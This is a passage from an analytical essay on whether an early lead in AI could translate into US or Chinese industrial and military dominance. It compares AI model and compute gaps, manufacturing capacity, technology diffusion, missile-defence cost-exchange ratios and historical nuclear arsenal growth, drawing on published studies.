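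These percentages compare test scores, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a long gap in time. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96, which means DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes. On a harder test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

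Even a gap in months depends on the definition, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American companies release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the American model just below it and three months behind the one just above. If American scores rose in a straight line between the two releases, they reached 110 in April, and the gap is six months. scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines, as CAISI does.

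The gap has both widened and narrowed. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months covers models released up to December 2025. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China may have been less far behind in 2026 than CAISI's figure suggests, although the four-month average does not compare countries.

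A single model release by a Chinese or American company can change the apparent lead in AI by months. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to bring China closer. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the model took 93 days to match a closed American model on another index but remained well below the leading closed models. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record.

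The gap also varies by skill. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint British and American government tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). None of the five subjects in CAISI's comparison covers controlling a robot or running a factory, where the gap could be larger, smaller or in China's favour.

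The lead may grow over the next year. Ahmed links the possible nine-month gap to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In late November, EconoTimes reported that limits on computing power could delay the next model from the Chinese company Z.AI until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to at least 12.

But today's gap might change if a country changed its policies. To ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those China develops itself and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other means. The same division matters if the United States tries to keep its technology to itself. If most Chinese progress is home-grown, secrecy would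 add little to an eight-month lead, but if most of it comes from American models, the lead could grow to several times that length.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power than in models. One example is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings contained.

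Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger data centre in China has computing power equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. However, they compared only one site in each country, and they think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

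The gap in national figures is smaller but still very large. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also report that the capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's computing power grew at that pace, it would reach the current American level in just over two years.

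The difference between the United States and China is mainly in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3. China has many buildings with power, but fewer and weaker AI chips to put in them.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and that Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total computing power output is therefore about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, has published results in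 which its chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. But the H200 dates from 2024, and a good chip adds little to China's total computing power until manufacturers can make it in large numbers.

Comparing chips by calculating speed may exaggerate the disadvantage in running automated factories. A chip running a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so memory speed can matter more. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's new chips offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming a price of $20,000. But Nvidia's software is more mature and gets more useful work from each chip.

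Whether a shortage of chips would delay Chinese automation depends on how much computing each robot needs. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a human brain, which Binder uses, is about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do. If each chip runs around the clock and so replaces four people, Huawei's 2026 output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, could supply enough computing to replace about 3.5 million workers. Nvidia's output could supply enough for about 92 million. China has more than 100 million factory workers, so on this estimate chips would seriously limit how fast it could automate. But Carlsmith's plausible range extends a factor of 100 in each direction. At the low end, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough to replace 350 million workers, and chips would hardly limit China.

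### The gap in factories, machines and power

China starts with far more industry than the United States. The table uses figures from the World Bank for manufacturing, the energy think tank Ember for electricity, the German machine-tool association VDW for machine tools, the International Federation of Robotics for robots and the World Steel Association for steel. The manufacturing and machine-tool figures are for 2023 and the others for 2024. The last column shows how long the United States would take to reach China's current level if US output doubled every year.

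| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Time at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in manufacturing | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 1.7 | 9 months |
| Electricity generated | 4,400 TWh | 10,100 TWh | 2.3 | 14 months |
| Share of world machine-tool output | About a tenth | About a third | About 3 | 19 months |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | 34,000 | 295,000 | 8.7 | 3.1 years |
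| Steel produced | 80 million tons | 1,005 million tons | 12.6 | 3.7 years |

The manufacturing figure probably understates China's physical output, because many goods cost less there, so a dollar of output represents more of them. China's advantage is also largest in metals and machines, which are the first things a country needs to expand in Binder's transition model. But much of China's steel goes into housing and other construction, and a country with plenty of steel can still lack the precision parts that robots need.

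American allies could make up much of the difference. Germany and Japan are major producers of machine tools and robots. By value added, the United States, the European Union and Japan together manufacture about a third more than China. So whether the United States starts behind depends partly on whether its allies would build machines for it rather than keep them for their own automation.

China is also expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this expansion as a possible way for China to narrow its gap in AI. In 2024, by official figures, China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States about 50. More than four-fifths of China's addition was wind and solar, which produce much less over a year than their rated capacity suggests. Even so, a country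 already building power plants at this rate would have less to change when it automated.

Starting size can be added to the formula for the production ratio. If S is A's starting industrial output divided by B's, then:

production ratio = S × 2^(L/T)

Measured by manufacturing value added, S is about 0.6 for the United States against China. If output doubled every year, an eight-month American lead would raise the ratio to 0.95, so the United States would still produce slightly less than China. It would need a nine-month lead to draw level. That lead would be 18 months if output doubled every two years, and four and a half months if it doubled every six months. Faster growth therefore lets a shorter lead make up for a smaller industrial base.

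This is one way a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill discuss in their podcast episode. Forethought's summary of the episode adds that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage. Such a government could clear land, approve power plants and move workers without delays from courts or local objections, and hold down consumption to free more output for investment. In Binder's transition model, though, extreme saving adds little at first. A central planner could also quickly build the wrong factories.

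Democracies have overridden ordinary rules too. During the Second World War, the American government stopped civilian car production and directed factories to make weapons. A democracy that expected to lose an industrial race might do something similar, but it would first have to agree that the danger was real.

Forethought's summary also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3 percent a year takes 30 years to double, and rich countries have usually grown at about that pace or slower. But if output doubles every year, a country with a 12-month lead can produce twice as much as its rival. That lead would amount to 30 years of technological progress only if invention sped up as much as production, and Binder's calculation shows that production could grow rapidly without any new inventions.

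### How long new technologies have taken to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, provides the best-known historical data, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and estimates the lag from how use of the technology later grew. The average lag is 45 years, but lags have shortened for newer technologies, from more than a century for steamships to about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones and less than ten for the internet.

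These averages include many poor countries and measure the time since a technology's invention rather than since a rival adopted it. The gap between two industrial powers is usually much shorter, so 45 years is no guide to how long a lead over China would last. The trend toward shorter lags is more informative. It suggests that a lead based only on having a technology the rival lacks now lasts a few years at most.

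A country can also adopt a technology long before using it widely. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how long they took to adopt technologies but widened in how intensively they used them. B might open its first automated factory soon after A and still need many more years to automate most of its industry.

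Britain's early cotton industry shows that legal barriers can do little once people know how a machine works. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in a mill of this kind, left for the United States in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The United States thus lagged Britain by about 19 years, but the bans may account for only part of that, since the young country also lacked machine builders and capital. Britain kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843, decades after its rivals had learned to build their own.

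Export controls on chips have been more effective so far. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, in December 2024. Epoch AI considers this memory the tightest limit on Huawei's production. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

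China has partly evaded the controls. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. About a third of the chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. It also calculates that if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, Huawei's output that year would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

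A government can also give up such a lead by changing its export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Four years of export controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. Such controls may therefore slow a rival's AI capabilities much less than they slow its supply of hardware. Automated industry needs both good models and a great deal of equipment, so its diffusion lag could fall anywhere between the lag for models and the lag for hardware.

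### Why a delay on one side matters

Binder doesn't worry much about slow adoption because he thinks it would only delay an industrial explosion. He expects AGI workers to enter the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks, and he points out that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. This is a good argument for office work, where a company can start using a new model at once, but a worker that needs a robot body can't start until somebody builds one.

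The difference between two rivals' delays in turning AGI into automated growth matters most. Suppose countries A and B start at equal size, A develops AGI eight months before B, and each country's output doubles every year once it has automated. The table shows how the production ratio changes with each country's delay.

| A's delay | B's delay | A's industrial lead | Production ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
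| 3 years | 3 years | 8 months | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 4 years | 20 months | 3.2 |
| 4 years | 3 years | 4 months behind | 0.8 |

A delay shared by both countries makes everything happen later but preserves A's lead, while one extra year of delay for A alone is enough to put it behind. Binder gives an extreme example in which the United States rejects automation, China does not, and China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. He expects that some government will always accept the technology because the profits would be enormous. That makes an industrial explosion somewhere more likely, but the country most willing to permit it could overtake the one that invented the technology.

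### A range for the industrial lead

A defensible range for L, the United States' lead over China, is from one year behind to two years ahead. The middle of the range comes from the gap in AI models, which most estimates put between four and 14 months. The upper end assumes that computing power limits automation in China and that export controls hold, so China's lag of about two years in computing power carries over to industry. The lower end assumes that the United States develops AGI first but then loses up to two years because it has fewer machines, builds power plants more slowly or takes longer to approve new factories.

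If manufacturing output doubled every year from each country's present level, a two-year American lead would give the United States 2.4 times China's output. If the United States started a year after China, China would have 3.4 times American output. Counting European and Japanese industry on the American side would raise the 2.4 to about five, if these allies automated when the United States did.

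Russia is in a much weaker position, since the American economy is already about 15 times as large. A two-year lead with yearly doubling would raise that ratio to about 60. Russia's lag would probably depend on whether China sold it robots and AI systems.

The range for China is a judgment based on indirect evidence, and the real lead could fall outside it. If chips are the main limit and China has to make its own, the lead could approach the four years by which Huawei trails Nvidia. Rapid improvement in AI could also let the leader solve its industrial problems before its rival had comparable models. But a stolen model or a decision to sell China more chips could remove most of the lead within months. The greatest uncertainty is how long each country would take to turn AGI into working factories, because neither has done it and a one-year difference could decide which is ahead.

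## What it costs to block a nuclear strike and to preserve one

How much extra output country A needs depends on the cost-exchange ratio k, which is the cost of blocking country B's weapons divided by the cost of keeping them usable. If k is eight and both countries put the same share of their output into the contest, A needs to produce eight times as much as B to keep up.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, proposed a much stricter test for missile defences. The United States would deploy them only if they worked, could survive an attack and were "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that adding to the defence cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it (k below one). Otherwise the Soviet Union could offset each new interceptor with cheaper missiles, and the United States would spend more without becoming safer.

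Nitze's criterion makes sense for two rivals of similar wealth, but a country with a large production lead could fail it and still win the contest. In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects to rejecting an otherwise workable defence because it fails the criterion. He points out that the criterion assumes the rival knows the true cost ratio and is confident of it. Without that knowledge or confidence, B might give up a race it could afford to continue. But A also has to estimate the ratio, and it could lose cities if its estimate is wrong.

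### Estimates for a national missile defence

Most recent estimates concern Golden Dome, the American missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* reports that the programme office expects to spend $185 billion, while some outside estimates exceed $6 trillion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says outsiders are "not estimating what I'm building." He may be right, since the government has not published the design. The aim may also be narrower than it first appeared. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against small attacks and attempts to kill the country's leaders.

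The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead priced a system that would broadly meet the aims of Trump's order, and put the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to the CBO details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 orbiting interceptors would cost $743 billion, about 60 percent of the total, and could engage only ten missiles at once. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years. CBO concludes that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have.

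Harrison (2025), in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, estimates that six missile-defense designs would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years. The cheapest would leave long-range missiles largely unopposed. The most expensive could defend against salvos of hundreds of missiles, but would take nearly two decades to complete and would still let some through. Two of the designs give American territory similar protection against long-range missiles, but the one that relies mainly on orbiting interceptors costs $2.4 trillion, compared with $406 billion for the one that relies mainly on ground-based interceptors.

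### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of range

An orbiting interceptor can hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the engines burn for only three to five minutes, and the interceptor spends most of each orbit too far away to arrive in time, a problem engineers call *absenteeism*.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that an orbiting interceptor could reach a slow-burning missile from about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers roughly 1/160 of the Earth's surface. The interceptors can skip the highest latitudes, so about 115 would keep an average of one in range. But B could launch when none was in range, so the study estimates that A would need 400 to guarantee at least one in range at all times. Each further missile launched from the same area at the same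 time requires about 400 more.

The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the time available. The study allows 220 seconds to reach a North Korean liquid-fuel missile and 120 seconds to reach a newer solid-fuel one. The shorter time raises the number of interceptors needed per missile from 400 to 1,600. Harrison uses roughly 1,000 per missile, compared with two to four for ground-based interceptors. CBO's design has 780 per missile, which allows two shots.

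Small errors about time can therefore produce large errors about cost. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that orbiting interceptors would be cost-effective at the margin against the Soviet SS-18. Stein, Lewis and Lair found in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) that this argument assumed about 600 seconds from launch until the missile had released all its warheads. They calculate that the SS-18's engines burned for at most 264 seconds, and that intercepting it after about 360 seconds would do little good. The smaller Topol missile burned for only 186 seconds. If A needs 45 seconds to detect a launch and respond, it would have 555 seconds to intercept under the 1990 assumption, but only 141 before the Topol's engines stopped. By the square rule, A would need about 15 times as many interceptors against the Topol as the 1990 assumption implies.

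The American Physical Society study also estimates k. A system to intercept one slow-burning missile would cost $8 billion to $13 billion. A system to intercept ten, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or up to $18 billion per missile. The rival can add a missile for about $20 million, so k lies between 400 and 900. The study rounds this to 1,000 and argues that the ratio would strongly favour the offence even if it were wrong by a factor of ten. It considers only North Korea, because defending against Russia's or China's more numerous and sophisticated missiles would probably be much harder.

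However, these calculations use 2012 prices for space hardware, and commercial prices have fallen a great deal since. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a ton. At that price, 400 interceptors and the platforms that carry them would cost $720 million, and k would be 36. But an interceptor needs sensors and rocket motors that a communications satellite doesn't, and the study found no American military programme that had achieved such savings across a whole system. Lamb and Grego (2026), who had led the American Physical Society study, were still pessimistic that October in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

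Cheaper launches alone won't solve the cost problem of space-based interceptors. According to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings* (2025), launch prices fell from about $10,000 a pound to $1,200, which CBO calculated would cut the cost of earlier designs by 30 to 40 percent. According to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), those designs ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, or about $200 million to $415 million for each place in the constellation. CBO's newer design costs about $95 million a place but needs 7,800 places, so the total is still close to the top of the old range. Launch is now less than 5 percent of that total, so any further large savings have to come from the interceptors.

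### How decoys raise the ratio

A could instead wait until B's warheads are coasting through space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, which gives interceptors much more time. Sherman (2025), in *Griffin*, reports that Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, considers this the easier task for orbiting interceptors. But by then the missile has released its decoys, and without air resistance a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If A can't tell them apart, it has to shoot at all of them.

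Suppose A fires n interceptors, each costing a, at every object it sees. B pays b for each warhead it delivers and adds d decoys to it, each costing e. Then:

k = n × a × (1 + d)/(b + d × e)

By the figures Pimpale uses, each current American ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million and has a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Three shots raise that chance to 91 percent. If B pays $12 million per warhead and uses no decoys, k is about 18. If B adds three decoys at $1 million each, a price chosen for illustration, B's cost rises by a quarter, A's quadruples, and k rises to 56. With ten decoys, k would be 105. B can't add decoys without limit, because they take up weight and space that could be used for warheads.

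*Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) gives the best estimate of the cost of blocking an attack by a large nuclear power. It assumes that the technology works and that a two-layer defence stops 90 percent of the warheads in an attack of 500 to 6,000. If each interceptor succeeds 90 percent of the time and the defence recognizes every decoy, the defender spends eight times as much as the attacker, or $60 billion to $500 billion. If each interceptor succeeds half the time and the defence can't recognize decoys, the defender spends 70 times as much as the attacker, or $430 billion to $5.3 trillion.

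Lower accuracy explains part of the difference. At 50 percent accuracy, a defence needs 3.3 shots to do what one shot does at 90 percent. If cost is proportional to the number of shots, this raises the ratio from eight to about 27, and decoys account for the rest. Moric later criticized the Golden Dome plan in *Dome of Delusion* (2025).

A would still be far from safe if it stopped 90 percent of the warheads, because 50 of the 500 would arrive. If shots fail independently, cutting the share that gets through from 10 percent to 0.1 percent takes three times as many shots, regardless of each shot's accuracy. The ratios of eight and 70 would then rise to about 24 and 210.

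A must also defend against the weapons B already has. By interpolation from Moric and Kadyshev's totals, a defence against 1,500 existing warheads would cost A about $140 billion in the favourable case and $1.3 trillion in the unfavourable one, while B would not have to spend anything new. IFSH's *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike*, a summary from the German institute where Kadyshev works, suggests that the United States might bear such cost ratios against a small nuclear power, but that a shield against Russia or China is unlikely ever to be feasible unless those countries reduce their arsenals.

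### What the rival pays

The attacker's cost is also uncertain. Moric and Kadyshev's totals imply that the attacker spends about $10 million to $15 million per warhead. The American Physical Society's figure of $20 million per missile comes from the Minuteman III, which the United States first deployed in 1970. A new missile may also need a silo, and Pimpale puts the cost of a silo for an American interceptor at about $21 million.

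New programmes can cost much more. Clark, in *Golden Dome*, asks whether the United States should spend on defence or on more missiles such as Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman III. In 2024 the Pentagon expected Sentinel to cost about $141 billion for some 650 missiles, or more than $200 million each. That total includes development, rebuilt launch sites and new command centres, so adding one more missile would cost far less. But if B had to pay $200 million for each added missile, the American Physical Society's ratio would fall to between 40 and 90.

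B would choose the cheapest way to keep its deterrent working. That might be another missile of a kind it already has in production, or another warhead or a few decoys if its missiles have room for them. The price of a complete new weapon system therefore usually overstates b.

### A low, a middle and a high value

These estimates give three values of k at today's prices.

| Value of k | Type of defence | A pays | B pays |
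|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (low) | Two layers, 90% accurate, recognizes all decoys | $80–120 million per warhead | $10–15 million |
| 70 (middle) | Two layers, 50% accurate, recognizes no decoys | About $870 million per warhead | About $12 million |
| 1,000 (high) | Orbiting interceptors, no decoys | $8–18 billion per missile | $20 million |

The middle value is the most reasonable for planning, because nobody has shown that a defence can reliably recognize decoys under realistic conditions. The American Physical Society study lists this among the problems that will probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years. The low value applies if the defence works as well as its designers could hope. The high value applies to missiles launched together from one area. If B spread its missiles across a large country, they would draw on different interceptors in the same constellation, so B's later missiles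 might cost A much less to counter.

The largest uncertainty is whether the defence can tell warheads from decoys. A mistake about this could make k several times larger, and A might not discover it until B attacked. A would discover an error in the price of interceptors while buying them, and k would change in proportion to that error.

### What AI changes

AI could make interceptors cheaper, but it could make missiles cheaper as well. The new ratio is:

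new k = old k × (share of A's costs that remains)/(share of B's costs that remains)

If both countries cut their costs tenfold, k stays the same, but if only A does, k falls to a tenth. The table applies this to the three values. It uses the accounts of the two launch companies that Pimpale examined, in which production makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending.

| Cost reduction | Low | Middle | High |
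|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for both countries | 8 | 70 | 1,000 |
| A's research and overheads become free | 2.5–4 | 22–36 | 310–510 |
| A's costs fall tenfold, B's threefold | 2.4 | 21 | 300 |
| A's costs fall tenfold, B's not at all | 0.8 | 7 | 100 |

Only the most favourable combination meets Nitze's criterion. But a country with a production lead doesn't have to meet it, and cutting k from 70 to seven would greatly reduce the extra output A needs.

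The advantage lasts only while A has better AI. If B later cuts its own costs tenfold, k returns to its old value for everything both countries buy after that. A would keep the interceptors it had built cheaply, though those in orbit would need replacing within about five years. Pimpale expects building a missile defence to take three to five years, so A might have to replace the first satellites just as it finished launching the last.

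Costs could also fall unequally when both countries have the same technology. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued during the Reagan era that cheaper computers, sensors and launches would help the defence, while offensive missiles would benefit much less because they were already a mature technology. Computers and launches did become much cheaper, but k is still well above one in the estimates for missile defence. AI might change that, though cheaper components alone have not.

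AI could lower k by shortening the time needed to decide whether to fire, even if nothing became cheaper. In the American Physical Society study, removing a 30-second decision period cuts the number of interceptors needed from 5,500 to 4,000 against ten slow-burning missiles, and from 36,000 to 16,000 against ten fast-burning ones. Removing that period would mean letting a machine decide on its own, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

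### Whether 100,000 interceptors would be affordable

Pimpale estimates that the leader in AI could put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit for $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a ton, that launch costs $100 a kilogram and that AI and mass production reduce the price of an interceptor to about $100,000. The launches and the interceptors would then cost about $10 billion each.

The launch price is optimistic. CBO assumes $500 a kilogram for the next generation of rockets, which would raise the cost of launching 100,000 one-ton interceptors to $50 billion. According to Stein and colleagues, SpaceX charged customers about $4,200 a kilogram in early 2026, although its own cost had been reported as low as $857. At the customer price, the launches would cost $420 billion.

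The interceptor's price is even more doubtful. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era design for orbiting interceptors that the United States never deployed. That estimate was $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. CBO's figure is $22 million, about 200 times what Pimpale expects. A single star tracker, the navigation instrument he uses as an example of an overpriced component, can now cost as much as he expects the whole interceptor to cost.

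At a tenth of CBO's figure, each interceptor would cost $2.2 million, so 100,000 would cost $220 billion and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $44 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford a very large constellation over several years even if Pimpale's total were too low by a factor of ten.

But B could respond for much less than A had spent. The table shows what A would pay for each missile B adds to a salvo, assuming each missile costs B $20 million. It excludes replacements and running costs.

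| Price of each interceptor in orbit | Interceptors per missile | A's cost per added missile | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | 780 (CBO) | $17 billion | 860 |
| $2.2 million (CBO, cut tenfold) | 780 (CBO) | $1.7 billion | 86 |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | 10,000 (Pimpale) | $2 billion | 100 |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | 1,000 (Harrison) | $200 million | 10 |

Pimpale's shorter article gets k down to 0.1 by comparing the price of one interceptor with that of one missile. In his longer post, A needs 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile in a salvo, so k is 100 even at $20 million a missile. Harrison's ratio of 1,000 interceptors per missile lowers k to ten. Launch costs alone would keep k at five, because putting 1,000 one-ton interceptors into orbit at $100 a kilogram costs $100 million, five times the price of a $20 million missile.

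Pimpale wants the constellation to stop a few dozen warheads that survive an attack, and he agrees that stopping B's whole arsenal is implausible. This makes B's response more expensive. If A could destroy nine of every ten missiles before launch, B would have to buy ten for one more to survive, and k would fall from 100 to ten, or from ten to one. A would also have to pay for the ability to destroy the other nine. B could spend its money on the weapons most likely to survive, so it might lose far fewer than nine in ten.

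Pimpale's case is stronger for ground-based interceptors, which he expects to fall in price from $70 million to about $3 million each. He thinks a company like SpaceX could reach a quarter of today's price without advanced AI, so AI would need to cut the price only a further sixfold. At $3 million, three shots at a $12 million warhead cost $9 million, so k is 0.75. That would meet Nitze's criterion, but if A needed a separate $21 million silo for each interceptor, k would be six. Pimpale suggests keeping several interceptors together and fitting each with many small kill vehicles, the parts that strike the warheads.

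### Low-tech countermeasures

B could make even very cheap interceptors a poor bargain by using decoys. With three decoys per warhead at $1 million each, k for Pimpale's $3 million interceptor rises from 0.75 to 2.4, and with ten it rises to 4.5. B would not need advanced AI to do this. The American Physical Society study, in its discussion of defences that strike while a missile's engines are burning, relies on an earlier list of countermeasures that countries had already deployed within the past 60 years and that North Korea could probably copy. Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily obtain highly effective countermeasures.

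B could also build missiles that burn faster. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, though they would carry less. If A needed 45 seconds to respond, it would have 55 seconds left, compared with 120 against North Korea's solid-fuel missile. By the square rule, A's constellation would have to be almost five times as large. Faster-burning missiles would cost B more than decoys would, because B would have to replace its existing missiles.

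Pimpale expects A's better AI to outpace B's countermeasures, and suggests that A could tell warheads from decoys by using lasers, which would push light decoys off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. If this worked and interceptors also became 90 percent accurate, k would fall from 70 to 8 at today's prices. A tenfold cost reduction that B couldn't match would then lower k to 0.8. The cost reduction alone would lower k from 70 to 7.

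## How quickly a rival could expand its forces or interrupt the build-up

To stay safe, country B has to respond before country A has built its new forces and learned to trust them, but it does not have to grow as fast as A. Pimpale expects this to take A two to five years. In that time, B could make more weapons, protect the ones it has, or try to stop A from finishing.

### How fast nuclear arsenals have grown

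In the 1950s the American arsenal grew about as fast as Binder expects automated industry to grow. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 299 warheads in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960, a doubling about every 20 months. Yearly production doubled about every 25 months and reached at least 7,178 warheads in 1960, or nearly 20 a day. Total explosive power grew faster than the number of warheads, doubling every 11 months, because the United States was switching to hydrogen bombs.

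The American economy was growing by only a few percent a year at the time, but the government could multiply warhead production because it started with a tiny programme and moved people, materials and electricity into it from the rest of the economy. B could do the same without automating anything, but only until it ran out of resources to move. A could also shift resources into weapons, and its total output would keep growing as it did so.

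The Soviet Union expanded its arsenal more slowly but for longer. Outside estimates put it at about 1,600 warheads in 1960 and 30,000 in 1980, by which time it had overtaken the United States. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia built some 55,000 warheads in all and the United States about 66,500. Despite having a much smaller economy, the Soviet Union and Russia thus built more than four-fifths as many warheads as the United States.

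China has the fastest-growing arsenal today. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that it has about 620 warheads. They report that the Pentagon's estimate rose from the "low-200s" in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. That implies a doubling every two and a half years, although they describe a doubling over five years. They can match the Pentagon's current figure only by assuming that China has produced as many as 160 warheads for missile silos it is still bringing into service.

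The growth of China's arsenal has since slowed. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that China added only about 20 warheads in the year to January 2026. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). To reach 1,000 in four years, China would have to add about 95 a year.

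| Arsenal | Period | Warheads | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1950–1960 | 299 to 18,638 | 1.7 years |
| United States | 1960–1967 | 18,638 to 31,255 | 9.4 years |
| Soviet Union | 1960–1970 | 1,605 to 11,643 | 3.5 years |
| Soviet Union | 1970–1980 | 11,643 to 30,062 | 7.3 years |
| China (Pentagon) | 2020–2024 | Low 200s to over 600 | About 2.5 years |
| China (SIPRI) | 2025–2026 | 600 to 620 | 21 years |
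| China (Pentagon projection) | 2026–2030 | 620 to 1,000 | About 6 years |

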